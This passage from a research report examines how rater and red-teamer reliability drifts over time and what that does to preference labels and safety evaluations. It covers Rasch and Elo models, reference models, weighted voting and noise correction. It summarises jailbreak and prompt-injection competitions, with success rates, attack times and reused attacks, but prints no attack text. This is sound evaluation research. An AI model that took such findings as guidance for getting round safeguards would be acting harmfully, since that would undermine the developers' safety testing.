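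If the shift exists, it would be hard to detect with agreement scores. Raters who work for the same supplier and see the same material might all shift together, so each would still match the others. Ratings of hidden repeats a few days apart would also look consistent if the shift took months.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use made-up numbers to show that a small shift could matter. If strain affects 20% of the labels and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer in those cases, they choose it three points more often overall. For two evenly matched answers, that is a rise from 50% to 53%, which adds about 0.12 to the difference in reward. Training on that reward could make comforting answers more common, by an amount that depends on how strongly the developers hold the model to its earlier behaviour.

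Collecting more labels wouldn't remove the three points. It might also reduce random error less than expected, because raters in the same group are not fully independent. The paper uses a standard formula from survey research, in which a correlation of ρ between answers within groups of *n* people multiplies the variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide only about as much information as 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation directly among preference raters.

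The proposed pilot study would give 200 prompts about grief, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety questions to three versions of Tulu 3, an openly available model, and measure features such as how soon each answer offers comfort. This would show whether the measurements work, but it would not test the raters. Another AI model, GPT-4o, provided the preference ratings for newly generated comparisons in Tulu 3's training, so a comforting style in the answers would not be evidence of strain among human raters.

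The direct test would measure whether a rater's preference for comforting answers grows as they see more distressing material. It would have to account for changes in the mix of tasks and would need records of what each rater saw and when. Companies and their suppliers keep these records private.

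## How does practice change the measurement of red teamers?

Red teamers produce attacks rather than labels, and an attack's success depends on the red teamer's skill and the model's resistance at the time. Both are likely to rise during a long programme, because red teamers learn what works and developers use the successful attacks to harden the model.

Suppose a team of testers succeeds on 20% of its attempts in January, February and March. It looks as though nothing has changed, but the testers may have improved a great deal while the model hardened by the same amount. A variant of the Rasch model describes this, with the model's resistance in place of the item's difficulty:

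$$\log\frac{P(\text{success})}{P(\text{failure})} = \text{skill}_t - \text{resistance}_v$$

Here *t* is the month and *v* is the version of the model. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) fits a similar equation to attacks by AI models, using the capability gap between attacker and target.

| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers' skill | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
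| Resistance of the current version | 1.39 | 1.89 | 2.39 |
| Success against the current version | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Same testers against the January version | 20% | 29% | 40% |
| New testers (skill 0) against the current version | 20% | 13% | 8% |

A company that records only the third row can't work out the first two from it. It would see the same 20% if skill and resistance had both stayed at their January values, or if both had fallen by the same amount. More attempts of the same kind would not help, because the results depend only on the difference between skill and resistance, as in any Rasch model.

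### Holding something fixed

The last two rows of the table show how to separate the changes. One way is to keep a *frozen reference model*, a version the developers never update, and have testers attack it now and then. In the example, their success against it doubles from 20% to 40%, a gain of 1.0 in log-odds. Since the reference model is fixed, the testers must have improved. Their success against the current version hasn't changed, so its resistance must have risen by 1.0 as well.

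The company has to freeze the whole system, including any filters around the model, and use the reference model sparingly. Testers who attack it every week will learn its weaknesses, and their success against it will rise faster than their skill against other systems. New scenarios of known difficulty would reduce this problem.

The reference model should also be neither too weak nor too strong. With 100 independent attempts at a 20% success rate, the 95% margin of error on the log-odds is about ±0.5. At a 3% success rate, the same precision takes about 550 attempts. Very easy targets have the same problem. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest with 217 active players. About 34% of them completed the last challenge, but about 98% completed the introductory one, so it could hardly distinguish one player from another.

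The other way is to bring in new testers and assign them at random to the same targets as the experienced ones. In March, the new testers succeed 8% of the time and the experienced ones 20%, so the gap in skill is again 1.0. But this measures improvement only if the new testers are as good as the experienced ones were when they started. The testers who stayed may have been better from the beginning, and the new testers may arrive knowing attacks that became public after the experienced ones started.

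The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests companies' safeguards, has published a measurement that mixes the two changes. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, expert testers needed 10 minutes to defeat one system's safeguards against biological misuse, but over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, for another system released six months later.

If the experts had meanwhile become twice as fast, testers with their earlier skill would have needed 14 hours, and the real difference in resistance would be about 80-fold. But the first attack was already public, so the 10 minutes leave out the time someone else spent finding it. The safeguards almost certainly got stronger, but the 40-fold estimate is very uncertain.

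Xander Davies, who works on these tests, emphasises in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that attackers and defenders improve together, and calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". Attack time also varies with the subject. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, so a tester who changed subjects would appear to have become more or less skilled.

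### What chess ratings can and can't do

Chess has a similar problem, because players improve or decline and a game shows only the gap between two of them. The Elo system raises the winner's rating and lowers the loser's, by more when the result is surprising. LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena* (2024) adapts this to a public game in which players try to get language models to say particular words. It treats each round as a match between a player and a combination of model and prompt:

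$$\log\frac{P(\text{player wins})}{P(\text{player loses})} = \text{player} - (\text{model} + \text{prompt}).$$

Separate scores for models and prompts save a lot of data. With 20 models and 50 prompts, there are 1,000 combinations but only 70 scores to estimate. After each round, the player's score changes by

$$\eta \times (\text{result} - \text{predicted chance of winning}),$$

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and η sets the size of the step. The model's and prompt's scores move by the same amount in the opposite direction.

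These updates don't solve the problem in the opening example. If the predicted chance is 20% and η is 0.1, a win adds 0.08 and a loss subtracts 0.02. With one win for every four losses, the changes cancel, so the ratings stay at their January values.

The ratings can mislead even when the target is frozen. Suppose 50 testers all improve by 1.0 and attack one unchanged model equally often. Ignoring prompts, the model's score changes after every attempt, but each tester's changes only after their own. The system will therefore account for the improvement by raising each tester about 0.02 and lowering the model about 0.98. The model will seem much weaker and the testers barely better. To prevent this, the company must stop updating the reference model's score.

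Other rating systems also track the uncertainty in each rating. *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (2021) points out that if such a system treats skill as constant, the uncertainty eventually becomes too small to allow large changes in the rating. Glicko, which Mark Glickman developed for chess, avoids this by assuming that skill changes randomly between games, with a variance proportional to the time since the last update. If the typical change is 0.1 after one week, it is 0.4 after sixteen, so the rating of a tester who returns after four months adjusts quickly.

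Duffield, Power and Rimella (2023), in *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating*, set out the assumptions behind systems of this kind: each player's skill changes independently of everyone else's, its future depends only on its present level, and the result of a match depends only on the two players' skills at the time.

Glicko's assumptions fit red teaming poorly. When one tester shares a discovery, many testers improve at once. Developers harden the model in response to successful attacks, so its resistance depends on the testers' earlier attacks. Glicko also assumes that skill is as likely to fall as to rise, whereas practice should mostly raise it, so the ratings of improving testers will lag behind their skill. A new model version may change resistance suddenly, so it is probably better to treat each version as a new opponent.

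A rating system can track individual players well even as the skill that a given rating represents changes over time. On his page *US Chess Ratings*, Glickman describes examining players aged 35 to 45, whose skill was arguably stable. Their ratings generally fell during the 1990s, which may mean that a given rating came to represent greater skill. These players served much the same purpose as a frozen reference model.

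Educational software that rates students against exercises has a similar problem. *A Multivariate Elo-based Learner Model for Adaptive Educational Systems* (2019) reports that Elo-based models seem to fit long-term use poorly, because students learn while the exercises stay equally hard. *Tracking with (Un)Certainty* simulated 200 players and 50 items, updating the ratings of both and picking items that players would get right about half the time. The spread of the ratings grew beyond the true spread and kept growing. A red-teaming programme that matched testers to targets in this way could exaggerate the differences between testers.

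### Anthropic's 2022 study

The best-documented early study is *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), which hired 324 crowd workers who made 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models. The study assigned targets at random from four types of model in three sizes, so no tester could look skilled by picking easy ones. The testers didn't know which model they faced.

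The team estimated each tester's effectiveness with a statistical model that adjusted for the type and size of the target, the hiring platform and how harmful the tester's stated aim was. Some testers were much more effective than others. But about 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks, an average of more than 600 each. The rest averaged fewer than 30, so the estimates of their individual effectiveness must be much less certain.

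The study's statistical model gave each tester a constant effectiveness, just as each coral worker had a constant ability, but it had no learning term. The study therefore can't show whether testers improved. Practice might also have affected its comparison of AI models. The team needed data from attacks on a simpler type of model before it could build the two types with the strongest safety measures, so returning testers had presumably had more practice by the time they attacked those two. That would make the safer models look slightly less safe than they were.

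Ganguli and colleagues also found that some workers reused a template to produce many low-effort attacks, since they were paid for each completed set. A tester's output could therefore rise with experience without the attacks becoming more useful.

### What recent competitions show

Public competitions have since collected far more attacks. In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in a contest on the platform of the security company Gray Swan AI. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports over 62,000 successes. The organisers added new scenarios each week and brought in OpenAI's o3 late, and the paper acknowledges that this may have inflated the success rate against o3. By then, participants had been practising on other models. Including one unchanged model throughout the contest could have shown how much this practice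 mattered.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later three-week contest on the same platform. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate against each model stayed roughly constant as attempts accumulated.

This might mean that participants didn't improve. But they could switch models and scenarios whenever they liked, and the organisers introduced new scenarios partway through, so participants may have become more skilled while attempting harder targets. Changes in who was still taking part could also have hidden any improvement.

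Some learning seems to have happened in jumps. Against several models, successes came faster for a while between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found something that worked and reused it. One participant produced 63 nearly identical attacks that succeeded across 21 scenarios and nine models. A tester's measured skill may therefore depend heavily on one discovery, and could drop suddenly once developers fix the weakness it exploits.

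Choice of target could easily affect a red teamer's success rate more than practice does. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a difference of 2.9 in log-odds, while the coral workers gained at most about 0.57. In *CWE-bench* (2026), a security test for AI agents, every agent attempted every task four times, so the abilities estimated with a Rasch model followed the order of the raw scores. Adjustment for target difficulty matters much more for human testers who choose their own targets.

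One resistance score per model may also be too simple. Across all the models, participants succeeded more often when the AI agent was using software tools (4.8%) than when it was operating a computer screen (3.1%). Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, they succeeded less often with software tools (8.9%) than with a computer screen (16.2%). Adding a model score to a scenario score can't reproduce such a reversal.

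Neither contest paper reports how individual participants' success changed with experience. In the later contest, a change would have been hard to detect for most people, because the busiest 50 accounted for about 88% of activity and the others averaged roughly 80 attempts and two or three successes each.

How much red teamers can improve probably also varies between programmes. *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, and more than half had less than a year's experience. Most of the testers Anthropic invited for *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) had attacked language models before, and some did it full time. If experience affects red teaming as it affects reading mammograms, the less experienced group should change more.

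### Who decides whether an attack worked?

A tester's success rate also depends on the people or programs that judge the attempts. Ganguli and colleagues asked three reviewers to rate the success of each attack in a random sample of 1,000. On a five-point scale, chance-corrected agreement among the reviewers and the original tester was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and then leaving out the tester's rating raised it to 0.55. Testers therefore seem to judge their own attacks somewhat differently than other people do.

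The way borderline cases are scored can greatly change the measured success rate. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people made 82 attempts, of which 52 succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were ambiguous. The success rate is 63% if the ambiguous attempts count as failures and 80% if they count as successes. This difference of 0.87 in log-odds comes entirely from the scoring.

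Automated judges apply a more constant standard as long as nobody updates them, but testers can learn what the judges accept. In the 2026 contest, a program checked whether the AI agent had taken the harmful action, and in most scenarios a language model also scored the agent's reply. Participants saw the reply before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and submitted only about a quarter of their attempts. The success rate was 12.8% per submission and 3.2% per attempt. A participant who learned to submit only promising attempts would raise their success rate per submission without getting better at attacking.

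The 2025 contest let participants appeal the automated judge's decisions to human experts. This helps when the judge wrongly rejects an attack, but participants have little reason to appeal when it wrongly accepts one.

Luck also affects whether an attack succeeds. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed the second time. A company that marks a scenario as broken after a single success will therefore reward persistence. If each independent attempt has a 3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 26% after 10 attempts and 78% after 50.

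Judges who become more lenient can make testers appear to improve. Suppose 20% of attacks really succeed each month, and the judges recognise 90% of those. If they wrongly accept 2% of failed attacks in January and 10% in March, the recorded success rate rises from about 20% to 26%. Testing against a frozen reference model won't reveal the mistake, because the judges will be more lenient about those attacks too. The company would need its current judges to rescore saved transcripts from January, as examination boards do with old essays.

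## How much harm does an outdated estimate do?

An outdated estimate does harm only when it changes a company's decision, so the harm depends on how the company uses the estimate. The known losses are mostly small, from under one to about four percentage points of label accuracy. But a company that uses an outdated error rate to correct its training data can end up with a worse model than if it had corrected nothing.

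### Where companies use the number

Suppose a company admits raters who agree with its own staff at least 75% of the time, roughly the level OpenAI looked for when hiring for InstructGPT. It turns away a candidate who scores 70%, although a gain of 0.57 in log-odds, the upper estimate from the coral study, would bring that person to 80%. No bad labels enter the data, but the company loses a good rater and never finds out, because it has no later labels from them. Keeping a rater who passed the test and then declined is worse for the data, because that person keeps labelling.

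A programme also misses changes in raters who lose work because of a low score. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) points out that a system that rarely consults an expert cannot detect when the expert recovers.

Companies can also use reliability estimates to weight raters' votes. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022), a survey of crowdsourcing, reports that this gave more accurate labels than a simple majority vote in several language tasks. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes multiplying each rater's share of the reward model's training error by a reliability score. How much an outdated estimate matters depends on the formula that converts it into a weight. If a rater's accuracy improves from 70% to 82%, a weight equal to accuracy should rise by 17%, while a log-odds weight should rise by 79%.

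Finally, a company may use its raters' average error rate to correct for wrong labels during training, or to tell customers how good its data are. These uses depend only on the average, so an outdated estimate does harm mainly when most raters have changed in the same way.

### When an old weight changes the result

Suppose three raters answer a question with two possible answers, and their errors are independent. The company measured A's accuracy at 70% and B's and C's at 65% each. A chooses one answer, while B and C choose the other. A's log-odds weight is 0.85, and B's and C's weights add up to 1.24, so their answer wins. The difference of 0.39 corresponds to a 60% chance that B and C are right.

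But A has improved to 82% since the measurement. A's weight should now be 1.52, which is more than 1.24, so A has a 57% chance of being right and the company has chosen the less likely answer.

The old weights give the right label 79.6% of the time, compared with 82.0% for the current weights. The loss is modest because the two sets of weights give different labels only when A disagrees with both other raters, which happens on about 18% of items.

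This loss appears all at once. A's weight overtakes the others' only when A reaches 77.5%, so if A had improved from 70% to 77%, the old weights would not have reduced the vote's accuracy. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights* that this pattern is general. As the estimate for one rater moves away from the truth, the vote's accuracy stays flat until a decision flips, and then drops by a step.

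Their numerical examples also suggest that overestimating a rater usually does more harm than underestimating one. Suppose the company measured A at 82% and A has since fallen to 70%. Under the old weights, A overrules B and C, so the label is right 70% of the time. Current weights would make it right 74.1% of the time, so the loss is 4.1 points, compared with 2.4 when A improved. A rater who gets bored and careless is therefore a bigger problem than one who improves with practice, whose old estimate is too low.

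### When everyone improves

Now suppose all three raters gain 0.57 in log-odds.

| | A's accuracy | B's and C's accuracy | Weight of A | Weight of B and C together | Likelier answer | Chance it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 70% | 65% | 0.85 | 1.24 | B and C's | 60% |
| Only A improves | 82% | 65% | 1.52 | 1.24 | A's | 57% |
| All improve by 0.57 | 80% | 77% | 1.42 | 2.38 | B and C's | 72% |

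B and C still win, but the company should now be 72% confident in their answer instead of 60%. When all three agree, it should be 98% confident instead of 89%. With the old estimates, the company would give every item the same label as with the new ones, but would believe that its labels were 74% accurate when they were 88% accurate. It might then pay for extra votes it doesn't need, or throw away pairs because they look too uncertain.

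Equal gains can still change the winner, because each rater adds 0.57 to their own side and the side with more raters gains more. If A had started at 80%, A would have narrowly beaten the other two at first, by 1.39 to 1.24, but should lose by 1.96 to 2.38 after everyone improves. Shared learning therefore mainly makes the company's confidence inaccurate, and changes the result only where a few strong raters were narrowly outvoting a larger group of weaker ones. Unequal learning also makes the ranking of the raters inaccurate, so it can change the result in many more cases.

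A theorem by Bai and colleagues helps separate these two kinds of harm. If a company's estimates are right on average, with some too high and others too low, and the raters' deviations are independent, then its weighted votes are, on average, as accurate as it expects. Shared practice breaks this condition because it makes all the estimates too low. Independent changes that average zero satisfy it, but the company still loses some accuracy because it gives too much weight to raters whose estimates are too high.

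That loss can be very small. Suppose A, B and C are each equally likely to be five points better or five points worse than measured. The old weights are wrong in only one of the eight possible combinations, the one where A has improved and both B and C have declined. In that case, A alone would be right 75% of the time, compared with 72% for the majority. The average loss across all eight combinations is 0.4 points. The upper limit that Bai and colleagues derived is very cautious by comparison, at 5.4 points.

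### What drift cost in an experiment

Mou and colleagues measured how much a fixed estimate of a person's reliability reduces accuracy in systems that either label an item themselves or pass it to a person, depending on which is more likely to be right. In one test, they simulated people whose accuracy followed the curves of three real annotators of CIFAR-10H, the collection of small photographs on which workers became less accurate during a session. A standard system, which treated the person's reliability as constant, labelled between 90.4% and 93.9% of images correctly. A system that allowed for the changes was 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate. The differences were similar with the annotators' real answers, although 200 answers per person were too few to confirm the smallest difference.

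In another test, the system looked for hate speech in Twitter posts, and the simulated person got better with practice. Using the fixed estimate made the result only 0.4 to 0.9 points worse. A typical rating programme might lose even less, because Mou and colleagues chose a learning curve in which the person overtook the machine partway through, and this made it especially important to know how good the person was at each moment.

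In the photograph test, the system did nearly as well without feedback on whether the person's answers were right, scoring at most 0.36 points lower. It had already learned how that person's accuracy usually changed over a session. A company whose raters followed a similar learning curve might therefore be able to correct old scores from the curve alone, but this would not work for a rater who didn't follow it.

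### One fixed score per rater

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, describe a training method that gives each rater a single score for the whole dataset. It starts with Dawid and Skene's algorithm. A rater can prefer the first answer, prefer the second or call a tie, so each confusion matrix *C* has three rows and three columns. The score *q* is the average of the three entries where the rater's answer matches the inferred truth:

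$$q = \frac{C_{\text{first, first}} + C_{\text{tie, tie}} + C_{\text{second, second}}}{3}.$$

The method then gives each pair its most probable label and discards the pairs it labels as ties. It also uses the scores to measure how much the reliable raters agree on each remaining pair, and gives more weight in training to pairs with higher agreement.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), two experts and two ordinary crowd workers judged each pair. The tests used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on the pairs without a separate reward model, and two related methods, SimPO and IPO. The table shows how often the trained Llama 3 model's answers beat an older GPT-4 model's, adjusted for length. Before this training, the figure was 30.3%.

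| Data | Training method | Equal votes | With rater scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | DPO | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| MultiPref | SimPO | 60.5% | 63.3% |
| MultiPref | IPO | 42.0% | 42.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | DPO | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | SimPO | 28.6% | 40.3% |
| HelpSteer2 | IPO | 38.7% | 38.8% |

Across two language models and three measures of quality, 32 of the 36 results improved, 15 of them significantly. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from knowing which raters are reliable. The method classed 29% of the MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under equal votes, and removing so many close pairs might help by itself. Huang and colleagues also tried removing the labels that raters were unsure about. This helped less, but it removed only 4% of the labels. A better comparison would have dropped the same share of pairs as the full method.

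Each of the six HelpSteer2 "raters" may also be a mixture of many people. The public data don't identify the raters, so the researchers treated the first label on each pair as coming from one rater, the second from another, and so on.

MultiPref does identify its raters. Most scored between 0.5 and 0.8, but some scored below 0.4, mainly because they had labelled very few pairs. The formula makes scores based on so few pairs even less stable. Suppose someone labels ten pairs. They get four of five right where the first answer is better and three of four right where the second is better, but they miss the only tie. Their score is 0.52, but it would have been 0.85 if they had recognised the tie. *RE-PO* (2025), which also learns one reliability value per rater, found a similar group of low scorers in MultiPref. A company that removed everyone in that group might lose good raters who had labelled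 few pairs.

Huang and colleagues did not study change over time, but we can infer its likely effects from their model. The score pools all of a rater's labels, so someone who was 70% accurate in the first half of a programme and 82% in the second would be treated as about 76% accurate throughout. In the voting example, this would give A a weight of 1.15, still less than the combined 1.24 of B and C. The method would therefore overrule A throughout the programme, when it should do so only in the first half.

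An outdated score would do much less harm to the agreement weights than to the method's choice of labels. If four raters each have a score of 0.65 and one disagrees with the others, the pair gets a weight of 0.59. If the dissenter's score should have been 0.77, the weight should have been 0.57.

Changes in the difficulty of the work could also distort the scores. Huang and colleagues argue that their scores account for difficulty, but Dawid and Skene's model cannot do this. If later versions of a chatbot produced pairs of responses that were closer in quality, raters who joined late would probably score lower than equally good raters who had left early.

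### From wrong labels to a worse model

Losing a few points of label accuracy usually does limited damage to the finished model. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained small language models on comparisons with different shares of wrong labels. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising that share by ten percentage points lowered the model's win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The 2.4 points of accuracy lost in the voting example, where about 20% of labels were wrong, would therefore probably lower the win rate by less than 2.4 points.

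More recent results are consistent with this. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) reversed some of the labels at random and compared the resulting models with one trained on the original labels. A win rate of 50% would mean the reversals did no harm. The win rate was 45.9% with 10% of labels reversed, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%.

Some real datasets may be in the range where mistakes do more harm. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, are noisy, although some of these labels may reflect differences in taste rather than mistakes.

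The harm also depends on the kind of mistake, which an overall error rate doesn't show, even when it is current. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model's benchmark accuracy fell from 84% to 76% when half of its training labels were random, but stayed between 81% and 85% when the labels were shifted systematically along the rating scale. This is somewhat reassuring about raters who become harsher or more lenient. But a shared bias towards a feature such as answer length can be worse than the same number of random mistakes. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, random mistakes mostly distorted the size of reward differences, while mistakes tied to an irrelevant feature could also change which answers the model ranked higher.

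### Correcting for noise that has gone

The most dangerous use of an old estimate may be to correct the training data. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) describes a correction that assumes raters reverse the true preference at a known rate ε, and that also works for reward models. Its effect is easiest to see on a single pair that many people judge. If a share *s* of raters choose the first answer, the correction in effect replaces *s* with

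$$\frac{s - \varepsilon}{1 - 2\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose 72% of raters would choose the first answer if nobody made mistakes, but 20% of labels are reversed. Then 63% choose it, and the correction with ε = 0.2 recovers the 72%. If the company still uses ε = 0.3, from a time when 30% of its raters' labels were reversed, the correction gives 83%, and the difference in reward between the two answers rises from 0.94 to 1.59. For a pair where 90% should choose the first answer, the corrected share is 110%, which is impossible, and nothing in the correction stops training from increasing the difference in reward without limit.

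Correcting for reversed labels with a rate that is much too high can do more harm than leaving some noise uncorrected. In simulations with no reversed labels, Luo and colleagues found that the correction raised the error in the learned preferences from 0.16 to 0.45. Leaving 10% of reversed labels uncorrected gave a smaller error, 0.36. The correction helped when they trained real language models and gave it the true rate, raising the win rate by 3.5 to 5.5 points.

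An old rate can also waste money. In theory, at a noise rate of ε, the corrected method needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as it would with perfect labels. That is 6.3 times as much at 30% noise and 2.8 times as much at 20%, so a company that planned for 30% when the rate had fallen to 20% would buy more than twice the data it needed. *CleanRM* (2026) argues that noise rates can differ greatly between pairs, so even an updated average can be wrong for individual pairs.

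### When is a fixed estimate good enough?

If a company's raters are all about equally reliable, it may not need to weight their votes individually, and would then have no weights to keep up to date. *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (2014) found that weighted voting was significantly more accurate than a simple majority except when most workers were equally good or all were equally bad.

Old weights also do less harm when each item has many raters. If fifteen independent raters are each 70% accurate, a simple majority is right 95% of the time, so better weights can add at most five percentage points. With three raters, it is right only 78% of the time. The benefit comes from the higher overall accuracy and may take many raters to appear, since Bai and colleagues found that the number of raters hardly affected the average loss in their simulations. It will also be smaller if raters share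 the same mistakes. Few preference datasets have enough votes for this to help, and Huang and colleagues note that very few public ones provide even several labels per pair.

Small changes in reliability rarely affect a weighted vote. The Mechanical Turk workers who checked questions and answers gained 0.09 in log-odds, which would change the result only if the two sides were already almost level. If raters all improve as much as the coral workers did, outdated scores are still fairly harmless when the company uses them only to weight votes, but not when it uses them to set a noise rate or a pass mark.

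A short programme leaves less time for drift, but that helps little if the company measures its raters on their first day, because both the coral workers and the classroom observers seem to have changed within days of starting. For a programme of a few weeks, a score taken after those first days is probably a safer basis for fixed weights than the entry test.

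## Which models let a rater's ability change over time?

The simplest models track a changing rater by giving recent answers more weight than old ones. More elaborate models estimate how fast each rater is changing, or assume a particular learning process so they need fewer answers. Every model has to separate real change from random variation, and most can't distinguish a change in the rater from a change in the work.

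### Windows and forgetting

Suppose a rater gets 70% of 200 gold items right, then improves and gets 82% of the next 50 right. The running average over all 250 items is

$$\frac{200 \times 0.70 + 50 \times 0.82}{250} = 72.4\%.$$

This running average is almost ten points too low, and it will rise slowly because each new answer is one among hundreds. In the earlier voting example, rater A had to reach 77.5% before A's vote should overrule those of B and C. The running average would reach 77.5% only after A had answered 333 gold items at the new level.

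One alternative is a *window*, which counts only the last 50 or 100 items. Another is *forgetting*, which multiplies the weight of every earlier answer by a number slightly below 1, called the discount, whenever a new answer arrives. If $x_t$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ is the discount, the estimate after *n* items is

$$\hat{p}_n = \frac{x_n + \lambda x_{n-1} + \lambda^2 x_{n-2} + \dots}{1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots}.$$

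The company can keep the fraction's numerator and denominator as two running totals. When a new answer arrives, it multiplies both totals by λ and then adds the new answer, so it doesn't have to store the old ones.

The table compares these methods for the rater above, whose accuracy is now 82%. The standard error is the typical size of the error due to luck.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error (points) |
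|---|---|---|
| All 250 items count equally | 72.4% | 2.8 |
| Discount of 0.99 | 75.2% | 3.3 |
| Discount of 0.98 | 77.7% | 4.2 |
| Discount of 0.95 | 81.1% | 6.3 |
| Last 50 items only | 82.0% | 5.4 |

Faster forgetting reduces the lag but increases the noise. With a discount of 0.98, the estimate is about as precise as one from 99 equally weighted items, however long the rater has worked. When the rater's accuracy changes, the gap between the estimate and the new accuracy halves every 34 gold items, which is nearly 700 items of work if one item in twenty is gold.

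The 50-item window looks best only because it starts exactly when the rater improved, and a company wouldn't know when that was. If the rater had stayed at 70% throughout, a discount of 0.98 would have raised the standard error from 2.9 to 4.6 points for no benefit. The right discount depends on how fast raters change. Since the coral workers and classroom observers changed within days of starting, it probably makes sense to discount older items heavily at first and less later.

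### Estimates that update without forgetting

Some methods that sound as though they follow a changing rater don't. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A Light-Weight, Effective and Efficient Model for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing*, describe a "dynamic" model in which worker quality evolves over time. After *t* tasks, of which a worker has apparently got *C* right, the model estimates the worker's quality as

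$$\frac{C + \alpha - 1}{t + \alpha + \beta - 2},$$

where α and β describe the starting assumption. If both are 1, this is the running average. The estimate changes as answers come in, but the model gives the first answer as much weight as the latest. Yang and colleagues wanted a fast method that reads the labels only once or twice, and they proved that the estimate settles down as *t* grows. That is useful if ability is constant, but it means that the estimate responds less and less to a rater who changes.

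*Space Warps* (Marshall, Verma and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar running count, used in a search for gravitational lenses, which are rare galaxies whose gravity bends the light of objects behind them. About 37,000 volunteers made 11 million classifications in eight months. The site mixed in training images, some with simulated lenses and some with none, and counted how often each volunteer was right on each kind. Each classification of a new image then changed the estimated chance that the image contained a lens, by an amount that depended on the volunteer's record so far.

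Marshall and colleagues also tried treating each volunteer's ability as fixed and estimating everyone's error rates from all the data at once. In the first stage of the search, the results were very similar to those from the evolving estimates. In the second, the fixed estimates may have done slightly better. Both approaches did much better than assuming every volunteer was 75% accurate. With that assumption, the first stage never found as many as 80% of the simulated lenses, compared with about 90% using the evolving estimates.

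Knowing which raters were reliable therefore helped a great deal, but letting the reliability estimates change over time hardly helped. This did not test whether giving older data less weight would help, because the changing estimates still gave old training images full weight.

A little evidence supports favouring recent answers. Wang and colleagues examined the records of two very active workers, whose accuracy on one set of questions was moderately correlated with their accuracy on the sets just before it.

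### A confusion matrix that drifts

A fixed discount treats all raters alike and needs gold items. Simpson and colleagues developed a method that estimates a confusion matrix for each rater and infers the true labels at the same time, so it needs no gold items. Dawid and Skene's algorithm also does this, but in the newer method a rater's matrix can change after every item.

1. The method puts each entry of the matrix on the log-odds scale, so that it can move up or down without leaving the range from 0 to 1. It stores an estimate and a variance for each entry.
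2. Between one item and the next, each entry takes a random step, so $w_t = w_{t-1} + v_t$. The steps average zero, so the estimate stays where it is, but its variance grows.
3. A forward pass, called *filtering*, goes through the rater's answers in order and corrects the estimates after each one.
4. A backward pass, called *smoothing*, goes from the last answer to the first and revises each estimate in the light of what came later.
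5. The method works out the true labels again, using each rater's matrix from the moment when they labelled the item. It then repeats the passes with the new labels until the results stop changing.

The random step in the second stage amounts to forgetting. Suppose the evidence about how often a rater flags harmful answers is equivalent to 100 observations, with 80 flags and 20 misses. On the log-odds scale, the variance of the estimated rate is about 1/80 + 1/20 = 0.0625. If the random step adds 0.00125 to this, the evidence is equivalent to only 98 observations, with 78.4 flags and 19.6 misses, which is the same result a discount of 0.98 would give.

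This method instead adjusts the amount of forgetting to the rater. It adds variance when the last answer made the rater less predictable, as measured by *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p*, the estimated chance of the answer, is 50%. In the example, a miss pulls the estimate from 80% towards 50%, and the method then discards about 7% of the stored evidence. If the rater flags again instead, the estimate moves away from 50% and the method discards nothing.

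For raters who are usually right, forgetting therefore happens mainly after mistakes. The method should detect a decline sooner than an improvement, because an improving rater makes fewer mistakes. This seems sensible for catching careless raters, but it is a drawback for tracking people who get better with practice.

The backward pass is most useful for cleaning up a finished dataset, because it uses later answers to revise earlier estimates. If a rater makes five mistakes in ten items on a Wednesday, that could be bad luck or the start of a decline, and the answers from Thursday and Friday help to decide which. A company choosing a weight for today's vote doesn't have those later answers.

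Using the matrix from the time of each rating avoids the problem in the voting example, where a single score for the whole programme gave rater A too much weight at first and too little later.

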